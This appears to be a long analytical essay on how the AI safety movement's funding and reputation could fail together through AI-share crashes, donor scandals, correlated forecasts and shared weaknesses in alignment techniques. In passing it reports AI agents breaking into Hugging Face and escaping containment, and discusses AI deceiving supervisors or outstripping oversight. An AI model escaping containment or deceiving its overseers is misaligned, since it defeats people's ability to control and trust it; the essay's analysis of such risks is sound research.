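A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares doesn't have to behave this way. Moskovitz said in a statement to the New York Times that AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but the head of a grantmaker would be likely to say that even if it weren't true. Grant records would be better evidence. If AI wealth is distorting the field, then as more of it arrives, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than groups whose research the companies can use. That difference could have other causes, such as technical research needing more money than campaigning, but its absence would be reassuring.

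### Money that would survive a fall

AI fortunes have grown so quickly that even a crash would leave them very large. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and to $1.5 trillion in November. After a 60% fall it would be worth $600 billion, nearly ten times as much as in March 2025. (Each share has gained less, because the company has also issued new shares to raise money.) The founders' pledges would then be worth about $45 billion, more than six times everything Coefficient has given. If the founders gave away a tenth of that each year, and an eighth of the gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive about as much each year as Manifund's eight funders gave in 2025.

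A field that grew quickly before a crash can still have more money afterwards than it started with. If its budget rises from $500 million to $2.5 billion and then falls by 60%, it is left with $1 billion, twice the original amount. But organisations that hired staff for the larger budget would have to dismiss many of them. The danger therefore depends on how fast organisations grow when asset prices are high, and on whether they treat pledges as income.

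Setting money aside for charity protects it from a donor's change of mind, but not from a fall in the price of the assets. When Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, they gave up the option of spending it on themselves. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, their value will rise and fall as before. A pledge that a founder can revoke is exposed to both risks. Cash in a grantee's bank account avoids them, but the grantee can still lose it if the donor's money turns out to belong to someone else, as it did at FTX.

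Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up government institutes to study AI safety, and these institutes don't depend on selling shares for their income. A stock-market crash would reduce tax revenue, but it would not automatically close a small institute, and the institutes could continue to test models if private donors withdrew. However, Berger told Smith that the institutes had found it hard to keep staff. They also depend on governments' priorities, which can change for reasons unrelated to share prices or the quality of the work.

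Older foundations could replace some of the lost money too. A few own small stakes in Anthropic. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reported that when FTX's managers sold shares in 2024, the Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth, the Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Losing these sums would barely affect how much these foundations can give. But AI safety is only one of many causes they might support, and a safety group that had never dealt with them before a crash would be competing for grants with charities of every kind that were also short of money.

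Some donors may want to keep AI shares because they could pay most when AI advances fast and safety work is most urgent. If prices crashed because AI had stalled, the field would lose money when it had more time to do its work. But AI shares can also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI progress. Pollard lists high borrowing costs and turmoil at the chip maker Nvidia among the causes of the sector's volatility in 2026. In a crash like that, donors would lose money while AI kept improving.

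Shares in a single company are a particularly poor hedge against rapid AI progress. If a rival built much better AI, Anthropic could lose most of its value, and the movement would have less money when progress was fastest. A donor who wants to profit from rapid progress could instead hold shares in several AI companies and chip makers. They would still be exposed to an industry-wide crash, but not to the failure of the one company that so many other donors already own.

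## If a scandal discredits the movement

A group can also lose its funding while its donors are as rich as ever, because they no longer want to be associated with it. FTX's collapse threatened the AI safety movement in both ways. Bankman-Fried's money vanished, and his fraud cast doubt on effective altruism, whose ideas he said he followed. Many AI safety groups that had never taken his money shared the effective altruism label.

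### How misconduct in one group harms others

Outsiders can rarely inspect a charity's work. Grant and Potoski (2013), in *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities*, point out that few donors visit the homeless shelter they support. If one shelter misuses its funds, donors may start to doubt the shelters nearby. AI safety work is even harder to inspect, so an outsider is likely to judge a group by others with the same name, leaders, donors or beliefs. Crypto depositors similarly judged their own lender by the failure of a similar one.

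Reputational damage can spread to groups that everyone involved knows are innocent. A minister who is sure that a policy group had no part in a fraud may still cancel a meeting with it, because voters might think it was involved. A graduate with two job offers may choose the one that needs less explaining to friends. High moral claims make the damage worse. In three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, people lost more trust in an organisation after misconduct if they believed it was a nonprofit than if they believed it was a business, because they had expected a nonprofit to behave better.

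Similar charities can also gain from a scandal. Suppose a disgraced charity loses $5 million in donations, and 40% of that, or $2 million, goes to similar charities. If those charities already receive $50 million from existing donors, who cut their giving by 4% out of distrust, the gain disappears. Studies of donations usually measure only the net result of these two effects.

FTX's case was worse than this example because the disgraced party was the donor. After a charity misbehaves, its donors can give their money to another, but a donor exposed as a fraud has no money left to redirect. Studies of ordinary charity scandals therefore probably understate the harm a disgraced donor does.

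### What happened after other charity scandals

Grant and Potoski followed 3,120 American charities from 1993 to 2008. In 2002 the website Charity Navigator began rating charities from zero to four stars. Grant and Potoski used tax records to calculate the ratings it would have given charities it had not yet rated, and treated charities in the same state and field as peers. When the average published rating of a charity's peers fell by one star, the charity's own donations fell by about 3.6%. Charities without published ratings showed no such effect. Charity Navigator's page for each charity lists similar charities and their stars, so the website seems to have created the shared reputation by showing donors which charities belonged together.

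If one of a charity's ten peers drops from four stars to none, their average rating falls by 0.4 stars and the charity loses only about 1.4% of its donations. However, a poor rating is much milder than a widely reported fraud.

Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, studied large shocks in media coverage and found that bad news about one charity increased donations to others whose missions were described in similar words. The increase did not appear when Xu grouped charities by conventional sector. Those sectors are closer to the groups Grant and Potoski used, so the two results may not contradict each other.

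A shared name seems to matter more than a shared purpose. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Myung and Hsu, 2022) reports six studies, some involving real donations. People who had seen a betrayal of trust became less willing to trust a new organisation, but only when it nominally belonged to the same group as the betrayer.

Hungerman (2013), in *Substitution and Stigma*, estimated that the scandal over sexual abuse by Catholic clergy in America brought other faiths about $3 billion in donations. In the working paper, Hungerman (2011) estimated that the Catholic population fell by 2 million. Baptist churches gained significantly, but the Episcopal Church, whose services are much more like Catholic ones, did not. People who leave a disgraced group may look for another with the same purpose but a different identity. If so, a safety group with no ties to effective altruism could gain from a scandal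 in the movement, while a malaria charity that uses the label could lose.

The longer-term results are less encouraging. *Religious congregations, charitable giving and welfare* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2011) compared giving in each area before and after an accusation against Catholic clergy became public there. Donations settled about 4% lower after five years. This early draft found no change in gifts to other denominations' charities, but the version published in 2015 found that giving fell for all social services in the affected communities, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Some Catholics who left joined another church within three years but later ended up with no religion, so other churches' gains may have been partly temporary.

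Bottan and Perez-Truglia favor the explanation that belonging to a congregation makes people more generous, so those who leave give less to everyone. Effective altruism also has local groups and public pledges to give. Someone who leaves the movement in disgust might stop donating to an AI safety group they still trust.

Surveys taken during a scandal can exaggerate its effect on giving. In February 2018 the British press revealed that Oxfam staff had used prostitutes during a relief mission in Haiti. Charity Times' *Over half of donors feel 'negatively' about the charity sector post-Oxfam scandal* reported a survey of over 1,000 people in which more than a third said they were less inclined to give to any charity, but only 5% had cancelled a regular payment to Oxfam. Another survey, covered by Sight Magazine, found that the share of people confident in charities had fallen from 60% to 54%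 since November, and that the damage was mostly limited to aid agencies. At another charity, regular donors gave less after scandals elsewhere, but few stopped altogether. In 2018, when scandals hit ten organisations, 4.4% cancelled, compared with 5.3% in 2014.

Oxfam's largest immediate risk came from a single funder, the British government. Oxfam had received £31.7 million from it the year before and agreed not to apply for more until an investigation was finished. In an opinion piece for Civil Society, Cotterill complained that senior politicians had used the scandal within hours as an excuse to attack the foreign aid budget.

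### Opinion and recruitment after FTX

In December 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists about FTX. Around half said the crisis had made them concerned about the community or the leaders of its central organisations, and over 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Most still trusted its organisations, and average satisfaction with the community fell only slightly. These results probably understate the damage, since people who had already left were less likely to answer.

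The general public was less likely to have an opinion of effective altruism that the scandal could change. Earlier in 2022, Rethink Priorities had estimated that only a few per cent of American adults knew what effective altruism was. Those who did included many of the journalists, officials and students whom AI safety groups most needed to persuade, so a poll of all adults could miss most of the harm.

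AI safety itself kept growing. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which had received FTX money, published a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That November, a year after FTX failed, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and announced a government institute to study it.

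This is good evidence that the scandal did not make people shun AI safety, but the field might have grown even faster without the scandal. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the resulting interest in AI could have hidden a large loss of reputation.

The growth figures also don't distinguish the effects of lost reputation from those of lost money. A researcher could separate them by comparing organisations that had the effective altruist label, FTX money, both or neither. The percentages below are invented to show how the comparison would work.

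| Change in income over a year | Had no FTX money | Had FTX money |
|---|---|---|
| No effective altruist label | +5% | −25% |
| Effective altruist label | −10% | −40% |

Here the label lowers the figure by 15 percentage points in either column, and losing FTX's money lowers it by 30 points in either row. Real figures would be much messier, because groups with the label were probably more likely to have received FTX money, and the fall in technology shares hit many of them at the same time.

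### From reputation to funding at Good Ventures

Public opinion should affect an AI safety group's income less than Oxfam's, because a few well-informed funders supply most of the group's money. If a group gets 80% of its income from a funder who trusts its work, and members of the public who supply the rest halve their donations, it loses only a tenth of its income. But the funder may also care what the public thinks, and give less too.

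In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes and did not plan to add new ones in the near term. These causes made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and it planned to keep increasing its giving in most other areas, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. The announcement did not list the causes, but people who knew about the changes said the causes included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Some work on AI risk also lost support.

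Many people in the movement assumed that Good Ventures feared bad publicity. Moskovitz replied that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because each cause also used up energy, attention and political influence. He considered these scarcer than money, and he was not convinced enough by some of the causes to spend them there.

Moskovitz had learned that people would hold him responsible for the distant effects of a grant. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz. A public statement helped only a little. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker that could fund unpopular work, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him for those grants too.

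Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and works on AI safety. It could no longer get money from Moskovitz, although AI safety was the cause he most wanted to support. Habryka called the policy a blacklist and argued that such unusual work had attracted other donors, including Tallinn. He also thought Moskovitz was wrong about what would damage the movement's reputation. Another critic noted that hostile articles since FTX had mostly attacked work on AI risk and billionaires' philanthropy, which Good Ventures was still funding.

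By Moskovitz's own account, reputation was one of several reasons for the withdrawal, so it is not a clear example of a scandal cutting off funds. FTX's collapse also contributed by removing another large donor. When FTX arrived, he wrote, "it felt like plurality was happening", and once it had gone he became fixated on the lack of other large donors. A second donor can share both the cost of controversial grants and the blame for them, so losing FTX left Moskovitz and Tuna with more of each.

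A funder who wants to do the most good might be right to refuse controversial grants. Suppose a grant would do 12 units of good and the same money would do 10 elsewhere, but the controversy would reduce the good done by the funder's other projects by 4 units. The funder should turn it down, while a donor with no other projects to protect should make it. When one donor dominates a movement, the movement may be better off if someone else pays for its most controversial work.

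### Would AI safety fall as one bloc?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the signatories as a "rare coalition". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reported that the statement also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

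The signatories included leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a philosopher who attacks effective altruism and several related movements as a single bundle of ideologies. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

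Anthropic's leaders argue that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, responded in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether building such dangerous technology could be right in these circumstances, but confident that anyone who tried to build it had a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances.

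These groups and Anthropic share some backers, so someone who looked only at the money could easily see them as one network. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and FTX backed both the Center for AI Safety and Anthropic. But if Anthropic hid a dangerous failure next year, its critics could point to dated, public objections they had already made. Those objections are more convincing because a group that calls Anthropic reckless can hardly expect much of the money Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away.

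None of the people named on the statement's website is listed as working for METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or Coefficient Giving. This doesn't necessarily mean that these organizations support Anthropic, since an evaluator may want to keep a working relationship with the companies it tests. But they can't use the statement to distance themselves from Anthropic if the company gets into trouble.

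Some outsiders have good reasons not to notice the difference. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that drew 173 million views. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collects more than 10,000 tweets by critics of AI safety and sorts them into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some criticised METR, and others accused people who warned about AI of trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly four years after FTX failed, the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

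Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group and later signed the statement against Anthropic, searched for accounts that were already pushing these attacks. His tweets therefore show that influential critics treat AI safety as one network, but not how many people agree with them. He also reports that public concern about AI rose sharply in the same weeks and that many lawmakers called for regulation, so the attacks did not stop the movement from gaining ground, at least at first.

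It's too early to tell whether the statement, now two weeks old, has changed anyone's mind. Critics who want to block regulation can ignore it, and most people will never read it. Officials, journalists and large donors are more likely to notice it, since their jobs give them a reason to tell the groups apart. If they do notice, the damage from a scandal should depend on what went wrong. These are guesses about four possible cases.

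| Scandal | Most exposed | Might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Another effective altruist donor commits fraud | Groups with the donor's money or the label | Safety groups with other donors and names |
| Anthropic hides a dangerous failure | Groups that have vouched for its methods | The company's public critics |
| A protester attacks an AI laboratory | PauseAI and other campaign groups | Research groups that work with companies |
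| Evaluators invent evidence that AI models are dangerous | Almost everyone in AI safety | Opponents of regulation |

In the first three cases, some of the movement would probably survive with its reputation intact or even improved. The fourth comes closest to discrediting the whole movement, because campaigners, researchers and Anthropic all use evidence that AI models can behave dangerously. If that evidence turned out to be false, separate names and donors would be little help. Having independent teams repeat the most widely cited tests beforehand would help more.

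## If AI progress turns sharply

If people who warn about AI predict, even in good faith, that it will soon transform the world and progress then stalls for three years, many listeners will decide that the warnings of danger were wrong too. If AI instead improves faster than the people warning expected, events could prove them right before the laws and safety methods they want are ready.

### When progress or revenue disappoints

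In 2024, when AI shares were rising quickly, the writer Benjamin Todd warned that they could crash. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia had more than halved in both 2018 and 2022, and he used option prices to estimate a chance of about 15% that they would halve again within a year. That could happen even if AI kept improving, because investors had paid for so many chips that they might sell their shares if AI revenue failed to double in a year.

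Some AI safety donors own AI shares, and Todd expected their other investments to fall along with those shares. People who had warned loudly of rapid progress would look like alarmists, and officials would feel less urgency about regulation. These problems could make each other worse. Groups that lose money cancel projects, their staff lose heart and quarrel in public, and hostile articles about the quarrels discourage them further. The loop resembles the one between falling prices and forced selling in 1998, but nobody has measured whether each round is smaller than the last. Todd's one consolation was that a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive by a couple of years.

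Anton Leicht's 2025 essay *Bubble Politics* explains why the political damage could be severe. Experts on advanced AI had earned officials' trust by predicting faster progress than the officials expected. After a crash, officials could check their memos and meeting notes against what had happened. Safety proposals would suffer because the case for catastrophic risk often depends on the fastest forecasts. Subsidies and special permits for AI companies would also suffer because governments had used the same forecasts to justify them. Campaigns with opposite aims therefore share a common factor, the belief that AI will soon matter enormously.

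Todd and Leicht disagreed about how to prepare for a crash. Todd wanted advocates to put on record that one was possible, and to avoid exaggerating what AI would do in the short term. Leicht thought it was too late for that, because sceptics would treat any qualification as an admission of error. He advised advocates to keep quiet during a crash and return when interest revived. Keeping quiet might protect one advocate's reputation, but if every advocate did it, officials would hear only from people who thought the danger had passed.

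A mild version of this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI bungled the launch of its GPT-5 model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "for sure" when journalists asked whether AI was in a bubble, and technology shares dipped, according to Transformer's *Bubbles can still change the world*. Policymakers soon asked Leicht's colleagues what the flop meant for AI. Yet by the end of that year, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, had reached 40%, more than Todd had expected by the end of 2026.

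In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) hoped that a crash would make effective altruists question whether human-level AI was near. Hardly any of them had been involved with FTX, but most had helped spread this belief, so a crash would test the movement's own reasoning. Bouchard was also sure that AI could do little of practical value for businesses, which was wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year between them.

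The commenter Mjreard replied to Bouchard that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade would be enough to justify the field, given how few people worked in it. On this view, the field should survive even if a crash lowered the probability from 50% to 10%. Another commenter, Arepo, objected that the same money might do more good elsewhere, for example in nuclear disarmament.

Recruits may be harder to keep than committed donors. A graduate who thinks transformative AI is 25 years away can study medicine now and reconsider later. But AI companies that were losing money would lay off engineers whom safety groups could not afford before, so a group with cash reserves might find hiring easier.

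### Falling shares without failing technology

Share prices, revenue and technical progress can move separately, and in 2026 they did. In May 2025 the campaigner Remmelt bet Marcus Abramovitch $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, defined a crash by three conditions, of which two had to hold:

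- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year falls below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre business earns less than $8.5 billion in any quarter.

By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, and in November Nvidia reported total quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Remmelt had therefore almost lost the bet by the time AI shares plunged that autumn.

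Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, gives a similar example from China, where an index of AI shares fell 40% while Chinese AI models gained global market share. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argues that the American fall reflects doubts about how companies pay for AI when interest rates are high, rather than doubts about AI itself. He compares it with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Many firms that built the networks went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and people used the networks.

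In *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, an online discussion from October 2025, one participant said a crash could slow AI progress by cutting research funding and could also be evidence of what investors expect. But share prices can fall because of export controls or trouble in Taiwan's chip industry, and such a fall would be little evidence about AI. The participant added that anyone who expects slower progress when shares fall should expect faster progress when they rise, which means people who ignored the boom have no good reason to be reassured by a crash.

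Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, saw a crash as the best opportunity to restrict AI companies, because they would be short of money and allies. He complained that the AI safety movement was not ready to use it, because too many members had become advisers inside institutions and few knew how to build alliances with artists, religious groups or other critics of AI. Tech Policy Press' *What to do if the AI bubble bursts* similarly suggests that policy groups prepare for a crash, since the 2008 crisis created an opening for reform.

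Several commenters on Remmelt's post gave reasons to expect little delay. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that AI developers can cut their research spending quickly, while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves, so a slowdown would leave a glut of cheap computing power. Remmelt agreed, and worried that researchers under less pressure to release products would use it to invent more efficient designs. Mitchell Porter thought that Google had enough money of its own, and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. Polar instead described a cycle in which disappointing models drive away investors, companies cut costs, and the next models disappoint even more.

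The companies that might rescue OpenAI look weaker now than in April 2025. Croucher cites the European Central Bank's finding that most of the big American cloud companies were spending more on AI in 2026 than their operations brought in, and were borrowing to cover the gap. A crash that left OpenAI needing help could also leave its rescuers short of cash. But Nesov's point about data centres still holds, because if an owner goes bankrupt, someone else can buy its chips.

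More time also helps only if the movement can afford to use it. Suppose the field has six years to prepare and spends $500 million a year, or $3 billion in total. A crash gives it two extra years but cuts its budget by 40%. It then spends $300 million a year for eight years, or $2.4 billion, so it can do less in total. A 25% cut would leave total spending unchanged. Projects that need time more than money, such as negotiating a treaty, would gain from the delay even if the cut were larger.

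Political attention might shift to a different problem rather than disappear. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu on jobs that earlier technology could automate. Between 1990 and 2017, 88% of the decline in these jobs' share of American employment came during recessions or in the months around them. If AI followed this pattern, a crash that caused a recession would make AI a bigger political issue, but voters would be focused on their jobs. Some critics already present the financial danger as the real one. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for taking warnings of human extinction seriously.

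### When AI arrives before the safeguards

Suppose one of ten safety projects will be finished each year for the next ten years. If dangerous AI is eight years away, eight of them will be ready in time. If it is only four years away, four of those eight will be late. Those four might include a research programme, a law, a treaty and a course for doctoral students, which share no staff, donors or ideas and have in common only that each needs more than four years.

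Adding quick projects would reduce this risk, but adding more long ones would not. If dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in four years or eight, a six-year project that would do 10 units of good is worth 5 on average. A less ambitious version that takes three years and does 6 units would be better.

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened, and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Some of the forecasts came from a panel he had joined, and others from surveys of AI researchers, the general public and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting political events. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. The heads of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

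| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
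| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Forecasters' mistakes were mainly about what AI could do and how much money it would make. Most had correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

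### Why separate forecasts fail together

If ten forecasters made independent errors, and each was equally likely to be too fast or too slow, all ten would be too slow only once in 1,024 tries. But their errors may have a shared part. Say each forecaster's error is F + e, where F is the error they all share, e is the forecaster's own, and a positive total means the forecast was too slow. If F and every e are drawn independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero, any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

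All ten are too slow when F is greater than all ten values of −e. F and those ten values are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, so F is the largest one time in eleven. A moderate correlation therefore makes it about 93 times more likely that all ten will be too slow than if their errors were independent.

Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public made the same kind of mistake, even though they read different things and answer to different people. Todd's results don't show that they copied each other. His explanation of his own errors suggests where F came from. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Others could easily have made the same compromise independently. Because all the forecasts covered the same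 18 months, their errors amount to one surprise rather than many independent mistakes.

Within the AI safety movement, many people can also come to rely on one person's judgement. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a report estimating when transformative AI would arrive. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, relied on it in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. A reader who consulted the report, the book and a friend who had read either might think three sources agreed, although all three relied on the same calculation. *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how one bad input can spoil such an estimate. One reader suspected that social pressure had made the report's dates too late, but admitted this was hard to test.

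If nine independent sources were each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 90% of the time. If all nine repeat the same report, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many more people repeat it.

A funder can also create agreement in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 research groups apply for grants, and 50 expect transformative AI within ten years while 50 expect it later. A funder who shares the first view approves 40% of the groups that agree and 20% of those that don't. The funder then supports 20 groups from the first camp and 10 from the second, so two-thirds of the funded groups expect transformative AI within ten years, compared with half of the applicants. Career advisers have a similar influence if they steer hundreds of people towards jobs that make sense under one forecast.

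AI could soon become the most popular adviser. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, with general chatbots about six months behind. A team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Small groups that could never have paid for one can now get a good forecast immediately, which should reduce their individual errors. But if they all ask the same system, they will share whatever errors remain. They could check for shared errors by asking systems from different developers and comparing the answers with what happens.

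People also agree because the evidence is good, and the movement's shared belief in rapid progress has served it better than most outsiders' beliefs have served them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that critics mocked as far too fast, has been among the most accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The danger now may be that everyone who learns from the forecasting errors of 2025 will shorten their timelines at the same time, and will all have rushed if progress then slows.

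### Alignment methods and a sudden jump in ability

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques under conditions that include a technical form of this shock, in which AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly. They worked out what each technique relies on, without running experiments, then asked whether each condition would leave a non-negligible chance of failure. They deliberately chose conditions general enough to affect techniques with very different designs, since such conditions are the most likely to make techniques fail together. Of the 49 combinations of technique and condition, they judged 27 vulnerable, 19 not vulnerable and three unclear.

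Their judgements about extreme or sudden progress were as follows.

| Technique | Vulnerable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Yes | People can't assess work far beyond their own ability |
| Training on another AI's ratings | Yes | The rating AI may be much weaker than the new model |
| Weak supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | The gap between them may be too wide |
| Debate before a human judge | Yes | The judge may be unable to follow |
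| Representation engineering | No | It works on the model's internal patterns |
| Iterated amplification | No | People divide every task into parts, which limits what the AI learns |
| Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Unclear | Goals might emerge anyway in a very capable system |

The four vulnerable techniques all depend on a supervisor, either a person or an AI, that can still judge the stronger system's work. A sudden jump in AI capability would therefore affect all four at once, even though they look like different safeguards.

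Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of the seven weaknesses, but they need a great deal of human work or produce less capable systems. Dung and Mai call this drawback a *safety tax* and doubt that companies would accept it if they feared falling behind. That fear would probably be strongest when progress was fastest. A surge in progress could therefore make the techniques with a lower safety tax fail just as competition kept companies from using the others. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might accept the tax instead.

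Their ratings are too rough to support a precise count of shared weaknesses. In the text, they call very high ability a weakness of Scientist AI, but in the summary table they mark it unclear. They also accept in the text that systems built by iterated amplification might deceive people, but mark the technique safe from this in the table. The comparison covers only techniques for shaping how an AI behaves. It leaves out monitoring, safety tests and legal controls, some of which might still work after the training methods failed.

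### Does an alarming event raise demand for safety work?

Rapid progress can also bring the movement support, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives some evidence of how. Shortly before the break-in, Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that a promising federal bill was likely to fail, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

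By mid-November the mood was very different. In *AI's four colliding crises*, Pandey (2026) called the break-in the first of a wave of revelations about AI security. At the end of September President Trump had announced that the heads of the leading AI companies had agreed to a voluntary safety accord. After winning the elections, Democrats were planning to introduce many AI bills and summon AI executives to testify. All this happened while AI shares were falling, so a crash doesn't always reduce political interest in AI. Todd and Leicht had expected a crash to make warnings look exaggerated, but this one coincided with new evidence for those warnings.

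The break-in wasn't the only cause. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, more because of electricity bills than escaping agents, and the Democrats' victory removed their main reason for blocking a bill. If the break-in mattered a great deal, the new Congress will probably spend much of its effort on how companies test and contain AI agents. If Congress mostly passes laws on data centres and jobs, the alarm probably changed little.

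The breach also created direct demand for expertise. OpenAI, for example, asked Redwood Research to help analyse it. But critics attacked the movement more fiercely that autumn, so the same event could bring a safety group both clients and opponents. Remmelt had advised against counting on such a warning. By the time an incident is convincing, AI may already be powerful enough to make responding harder, and companies may win support for building supposedly safer versions.

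The table gives rough judgements about how six kinds of AI safety bet would fare under each shock.

| Bet | Progress or revenue disappoints | Progress outruns plans |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term research | Gains time, may lose funding | Loses, because results come too late |
| Ways to use untrustworthy AI safely | Loses urgency | Gains users, if the methods work on stronger models |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Loses attention | Gains clients, but its tests go out of date sooner |
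| Campaigns to limit AI development | Gain from weaker companies, lose credibility | Gain public support, have less time |
| Laws requiring safety measures | Lose urgency, face weaker lobbying | Gain votes, may take effect too late |
| Training programmes | Lose applicants, gain dismissed engineers | Lose, because graduates arrive late |

A donor who supports both long-term research and ways to use untrustworthy AI is better protected than one who supports either alone, because the pace of AI progress affects the two differently. But the table assumes funding is available. If AI shares fell while AI kept improving, a group could have more work and less money.

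Some bets offset each other for a worse reason. David T, another commenter on Bouchard's post, pointed out that theories of how to make AI go well can conflict, so that if one project helps, another does harm. For example, a donor might diversify by funding one group to help a company build advanced AI more safely and another to stop the company from building it. The two grants would achieve very little if each group mainly undid the other's work.

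## Reserves, stress tests and separation between organisations

An AI safety group can decide how much cash to hold, who else might have a claim on that cash, and how closely to tie its name and leadership to those of other groups, even though it can't stop a donor from going bankrupt or a stranger from committing fraud. Banks face similar choices, and their crises provide most of the evidence about which protections work.

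### Reserves

A bank has two kinds of buffer. Its *capital* is what it owns minus what it owes, so a bank with $100 of assets and $92 of debts can lose $8 and still repay everyone. Its *liquid assets*, such as cash and government bonds, let it pay people who want their money today. A charity's *reserve*, the money it keeps unspent so it can continue when income stops, has to both absorb losses and cover immediate payments.

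A bank's capital buffer also protects other banks. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, by Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist May, models a network of debts between banks, as Acemoglu and colleagues do. In the model, more capital makes the first failure less likely and helps stop it from spreading. Haldane and May recommend the largest buffers for the banks whose failure would harm the most other banks, and they want banks to build up buffers in booms and draw on them in recessions.

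Both rules would suit the AI safety movement. A training programme that supplies thirty groups with recruits should hold more cash than a group nobody depends on. Groups can build reserves more easily while fortunes made in AI are large than after a crash.

A reserve lasts longer than its size suggests if some income continues. Suppose a group holds R months of spending, loses a fraction L of its income and cuts its spending by a fraction c. The reserve then lasts

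R / (L − c)

months. A six-month reserve lasts ten months if the group loses 60% of its income and cuts nothing, and fifteen if it also cuts spending by a fifth.

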